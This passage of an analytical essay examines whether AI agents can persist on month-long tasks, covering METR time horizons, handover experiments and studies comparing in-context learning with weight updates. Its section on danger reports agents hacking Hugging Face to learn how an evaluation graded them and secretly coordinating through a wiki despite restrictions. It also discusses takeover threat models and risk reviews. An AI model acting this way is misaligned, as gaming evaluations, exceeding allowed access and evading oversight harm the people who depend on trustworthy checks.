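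|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 80% success | 5 hours | 2.4 hours | 45 minutes |
| Task length at 99% success | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Chance of completing a 167-hour task | 0.07% | 6% | 19% |

The "under 1 second" figure is absurd and shows how unreliable these curves are at the extremes. Ord notes that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the curve with *k*, yet gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. There isn't enough data yet to tell which is right.

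Ord also found that *k* hardly changed as models improved, which bears more directly on persistence. The models became less likely to fail at each stage of a task, but their risk of failing still didn't fall as steeply over the course of the task as a person's does. This could be evidence that people learn on the job in a way that agents with frozen weights don't.

That reading goes too far, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also make the risk appear to fall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 64 hours on the easier half of tasks and 4 hours on the harder half, with constant risk within each group. It would complete 73% of four-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to that result would predict a success rate below 1% on 64-hour tasks, but the real rate would be 25%, because the agent would still complete half of the easy ones. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that METR's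 tasks are mixed in this way. An agent's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. All of these curves compare short tasks with different, longer tasks, so they can't show whether an agent becomes more or less reliable between the first hour and the tenth.

A fixed success rate may also be too strict a standard, since people often fail long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead uses the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

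### Why a long task may not test persistence

The time a person needs for a task can be very different from the time an agent spends on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. An agent might finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon. But Opus 4.5 was much slower than people at Pokémon Red. The game takes a person 25 hours, only slightly longer than the longest tasks METR can assess, and Opus 4.5 was still playing after months.

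METR's tasks are also self-contained. METR describes a two-hour task as one a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. Someone in the second month of a job relies on what they learned in the first, and a notes-based agent that works for months has to build up and keep the same kind of knowledge. An agent can have a long time horizon on METR's tasks without ever having built up or kept such knowledge.

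The tasks also don't test handover between sessions, because each attempt is one run in one environment. Some harnesses METR uses, such as Claude Code and Codex, can compact the history during a run, but the horizon doesn't separate runs with compaction from runs without it. A model could therefore improve its horizon by solving hard problems inside a single context window.

METR has an answer to part of this objection. It excludes jobs that people could split into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is repairing a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem and the agent has to know what it has already tried. When METR announced the 2025 paper, it also said that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

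This is a good argument that a rising horizon reflects better memory within a run. An agent that kept forgetting its failed repairs would do badly on such tasks. The rise in learning speed on *EdgeBench* also supports this. But greater skill would also raise the horizon, since a better model finds the fault in fewer attempts and has less to remember.

The Claude runs of Pokémon show that a model's time horizon can grow a lot without a matching gain in persistence. Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5 and played much faster, but it still stalled for months in the same cave.

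Ordinary work differs from METR's tasks in other ways that matter for long jobs. METR acknowledges that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can apply reinforcement learning.

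Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their internal work. Extrapolating METR's scale gives September's leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When the comparison uses the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times.

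The 26.7-hour figure was converted from scores on other benchmarks, not measured by METR. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. If a fifth of the requests in an office were impossible as written, no model could reach 80% success at any task length. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is far larger than the errors ErnestScribbler found in the human timings, so a one-month horizon on METR's tasks would not justify leaving an agent to do an employee's work for a month.

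### An experiment that would measure persistence

A direct test would keep the tasks the same and change only the number of handovers. Researchers would choose many tasks that each take a person about 40 hours, and give the agent the same total token budget every time. In one condition, the agent would work with as few interruptions as the context window allowed. In the others, the harness would clear the context window 4 or 19 times, at even intervals, and each new session would start with only the files and notes from the previous one. Nineteen handovers match a month of 20 working days with a break every night.

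If each handover multiplies the chance of success by a fixed number *r*, then the chance after *n* handovers is

S(n) = S(0) × r^n

The invented models in the next table show why this would be more informative than a time horizon.

| Model | r | No handovers | 4 handovers | 19 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.95 | 60% | 49% | 23% |
| More skilled | 0.95 | 80% | 65% | 30% |
| More persistent | 0.99 | 60% | 58% | 50% |

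The more skilled model would have a longer time horizon than the older model, while the more persistent model would have the same horizon as the older one. Yet over a simulated month, the persistent model would succeed far more often than either of the other two. If *r* rose with the horizon across generations of real models, the horizon would still be a useful predictor of persistence.

The tasks should also help researchers find out why a handover did damage. Each could include a fact, like the cook's key, that the agent learns early and needs late; a promising approach that doesn't work; and a rule that applies throughout. The researchers could then count how often the agent lost the fact, retried the failed approach or broke the rule. In another condition, the agent could search a complete log of its earlier sessions. If this reversed most of the drop in success, inadequate notes would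 be the main cause of that drop.

A standard test at the 5% level would need about 390 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%. METR's usual evaluation already involves about 1,000 runs of each model, though much shorter ones. Repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome, so the researchers would need many different tasks, not just many attempts at a few. They would not have to time people doing the tasks, because they would be comparing each model with itself on the same tasks.

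## Is forgetting a structural limit of frozen weights?

Nobody appears to have run a handover experiment of that kind, so the claim that frozen weights impose a lasting limit still rests largely on argument. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made a widely discussed case for it in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the show, such as one that tidies transcripts, and rated the models five out of ten at this work. The bigger problem was that they did not improve with practice, whereas a human editor notices small things, learns what the audience likes, and is much better after six months.

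Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who reads the instructions and tries to play. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became, and Patel thinks users have no other way to teach a model.

Another common comparison is with a person who can't form new memories. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hold a conversation but soon forgot that it had taken place. A notes-based agent is like a patient with this condition who keeps a notebook. However, Molaison could still learn some skills. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. A frozen model doesn't improve with practice in this way. But it can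 take in a million tokens of its own history at once, which no patient can do with a notebook.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines it in agents as using experience to update the weights, the lasting contents of the harness, or both, so an agent that only improves its notes can qualify. Patel sets a higher bar, requiring an agent to learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person does.

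### Four claims in the structural case

The argument that forgetting is a structural limit of frozen weights combines four claims: notes carry little information, practised skill is hard to put into words, an agent has to know what to look up, and errors in notes persist. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

The harness, not the weights, limits the size of an agent's notes. Hu limited notes to roughly 1,000 tokens for Pokémon Sapphire, about a five-hundredth of what Fable 5 wrote in 2,000 turns of FireRed. Retained reasoning and compaction keep much more, which is why GPT-6 Astra did so much better on ARC-AGI-3 in the richer harness, and a searchable log keeps everything. The remaining limit is the context window. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) point out that old and new experiences compete for space in the context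 window, whereas experience stored in the weights takes up none.

The claim about practised skill is harder to answer, though one of Patel's examples doesn't really support it. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for it. One more sentence would have prevented that. Patel's experience of writing essays with a model is better evidence. The model's suggestions were bad and improved only after Patel rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. By the end of the session, the model had lost what it had picked up about Patel's style.

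But the model in this example did pick up a style from a sample in its context window, without anyone describing the style in words. A harness could save such samples and show them to the model again the next day. An agent can also store a skill as code, as Astra did when it wrote programs to play a maze game. The saxophone students are beginners, while a strong model is more like a professional who has joined a new band and finds notes on the songs quite useful. How much a reader can get from a note depends on what the reader can already do, so a better model can get more from the same note.

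None of this helps much with a skill that takes a huge amount of practice and can't be described briefly. Amber Eye, a program that plays Slay the Spire, needed millions of games, and no set of samples in a context window could replace them.

An agent also has to know what to look up. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies agents that revise written skills while the model stays frozen, and notes that the agent still has to decide which tasks should use each skill. A person who meets the cook may think of the locked door without trying, but an agent with a log of 100,000 steps won't search it unless it suspects that something there matters. A harness can search automatically at every step, or attach a trigger to each guide, as *AgenticSTS* did. But then someone has to decide in advance what counts as a match, and the cook's name may not resemble anything in a note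 about a door.

Errors in notes can persist. Fable 5, for example, kept mistaking its game for Pokémon Ruby. But errors in weights persist too, and nobody can remove them by deleting a line, as they could in notes. One of the two training methods Mirtaheri and colleagues tested lowered an agent's success rate on one set of tasks from 57.7% to 44.8%. The persistence of errors in notes is therefore a poor argument against frozen weights in particular.

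### What unlimited storage proves

In principle, frozen weights don't limit what a model and its files can store together, because a model with unlimited files can keep any record that fits in text. It could even carry out any computation if it followed rules reliably. Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer does this with a fixed table of rules and an endless tape to write on. The language model would serve as the table and its files as the tape.

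This shows only that some way of using the files would work, but a given model may not find it. The agent can read only one context window at a time, so to use a much longer log it has to summarise it part by part, again guessing which details will matter.

An agent could partly get around this limit by writing a program that trains a small neural network on millions of practice games, saving the network as a file, and consulting it before each move. The language model's weights would stay frozen, but the system as a whole would have learned by changing the small network's weights. Whether the saved network counts as a note depends on how broadly the term is defined.

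### Changing the weights on the job

Developers could also update the language model itself. In a reply to Patel's essay, one *AI 2027* author describes a makeshift approach in which a developer trains the model further every week, and eventually every day, partly on data from real jobs. The agent's weights would still be frozen during each job, but they could incorporate what it learned within a week. That author gave even odds of this kind of flexible learning by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032.

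Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, thinks reinforcement learning could work much like human learning, in which people notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree. He also doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. At the time, agents couldn't match what a human programmer does in three hours, and he blamed that on poor agency and general confusion.

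In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues published a direct comparison of learning in context and learning in weights. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. In each environment, the model worked through the tasks one after another, making 16 attempts at each. The researchers scored these attempts before letting the model learn from them, so any rise in score had to come from what it had learned on earlier tasks.

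To learn in context, the agent reread transcripts of its past attempts. To learn in weights, it trained a small set of added parameters called an adapter. One training method, GRPO, compares the attempts in a round by giving each an advantage

A = r − r̄

where *r* is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average for the round. If four of 16 attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25. The successes then have an advantage of 0.75 and the failures −0.25, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If all 16 get 0, every advantage is zero and the round teaches nothing. The other method, SDPO, shows a copy of the model a successful attempt, or feedback if there was no success, and trains the model to predict what the better-informed copy would write.

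| What the agent could change | Repository | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights (SDPO) | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights (GRPO) | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and weights (GRPO) | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

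The two context rows use the policy with the best average, which kept one successful attempt per task until the space ran out. Learning in context raised the average by 20.6 points with frozen weights, and GRPO alone raised it by 8.2. Adding GRPO to this policy added only another 2.2 points and made the agent slightly worse with the apps. GRPO added 6.3 points to a weaker policy that also kept failed attempts.

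The two kinds of learning also changed different habits. With transcripts to read, the agent spent less time rediscovering how its environment worked, but it often skipped checks that the new task needed. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. In one attempt, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of $29.75 and submitted without rechecking the requests. Across 16 attempts, it inspected the final state 6% of the time and succeeded ten times. With GRPO added, it did so 44% of the time and succeeded in every attempt.

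This supports a mild version of the structural view, in which training passes on some habits that examples in context don't. But no method in the study included an instruction to check, which might have worked just as well. The streams were also short, at 21 to 44 tasks, and the agent reread whole transcripts rather than notes. The experiment shows that a frozen model can learn a lot from its own past, but it didn't test histories far too long to reread.

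Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen agent stored verdicts and corrections from its work in an external memory. With Mistral Large, its single-attempt success rate was 2.6 times that of a version that could only search fixed documents. It also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that trains a deployed agent on its experience as it works, using one attempt at a time, so it doesn't need 16 tries at every job. Mirtaheri and colleagues report that updating the weights with this system beat in-context learning on a test of following instructions under adversarial conditions.

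It is also unclear how well either kind of learning lasts when the work changes. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out that agents that rewrite their own harness have shown large gains mainly on benchmarks with a single, unchanging domain. Weight updates have a similar weakness, since training on one task can damage performance on another.

### Does a poor memory make AI less dangerous?

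Some people find the forgetting reassuring. An AI trying to gain power despite resistance would have to pursue its goal for months, notice which methods had stopped working, and remember whom it had deceived and what it had told them. If this requires learning on the job, an agent that forgets what it learns will fail. Its notes may also expose it, because anyone who finds them can read the plan.

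The published arguments nearest to this one are more limited. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that either models will soon learn on the job or artificial general intelligence is not imminent. That concerns timing, and Patel had written in June that preparing for a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 still made sense. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between agents' capability and their reliability protects people from a sudden takeover for now, but expects the gap to close. Forgetting is one of several causes of unreliability, so this protection might survive a fix to agents' memory or disappear without one.

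Critics reply that some harmful acts, such as breaking into a computer system, may fit in a single session, where a strong model has little need for notes. They also argue that many short-lived agents can share work that none could finish alone.

The incidents of summer 2026 lend some support to the second reply. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relay Patel's description of these groups as a series of secret "civilizations" that started, disappeared and started again. Notes on a wiki can outlast the agents that write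 them. But the incidents are better evidence of coordination than of persistence, because the agents' aims were fairly narrow, such as cheating on tasks and getting resources, and starting again does not show that they were carrying on a plan.

An attacker who needs only one success can also make up for unreliable agents by running many of them. If an attack has a 1% chance of success and 300 agents try it independently, at least one succeeds about 95% of the time. In practice the chance would be lower, because copies of one model often fail in the same way and early attempts may alert the defenders.

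Official risk assessments rely on models' limited capabilities, though not specifically on forgetting. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

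That conclusion is about limited capabilities in general and doesn't single out persistence. The headline claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) don't single it out either. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A long secret project would probably need a good memory, but a short one might not, so the low-risk judgement is weak evidence that forgetting keeps these models safe.

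A judgement that rests on limited capability also needs reassessing as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models automating AI research was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What would count against each view

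The structural view would be hard to defend if a frozen agent worked through a thousand or more compactions, in a setting its training didn't cover, and lost facts no more often near the end than near the start. Patel's own example suggests another test. If a frozen model with notes worked as a video editor for six months and came to understand the channel as well as a human hire would, the saxophone comparison would not hold.

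If performance levelled off across model generations, that would count against the capability view. The evidence would be stronger if a copy of the same model that trained on the same experience kept improving after the frozen copy had levelled off. Mirtaheri and colleagues' method could test this with a leading model and a stream of thousands of tasks. The trained copy would have to outscore the frozen copy by much more than 2.2 points to show that notes were the obstacle.

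The inference that forgetting makes agents less dangerous needs a different test, because an agent could forget a great deal and still do harm. Researchers could run the handover experiment with a harmful project in a sealed environment. If the agents regularly finished the project from handover notes alone, forgetting would offer little protection. If they failed at the handovers but succeeded once they could search a complete log, that would show that forgetting had been a real barrier, though a better harness could remove it.
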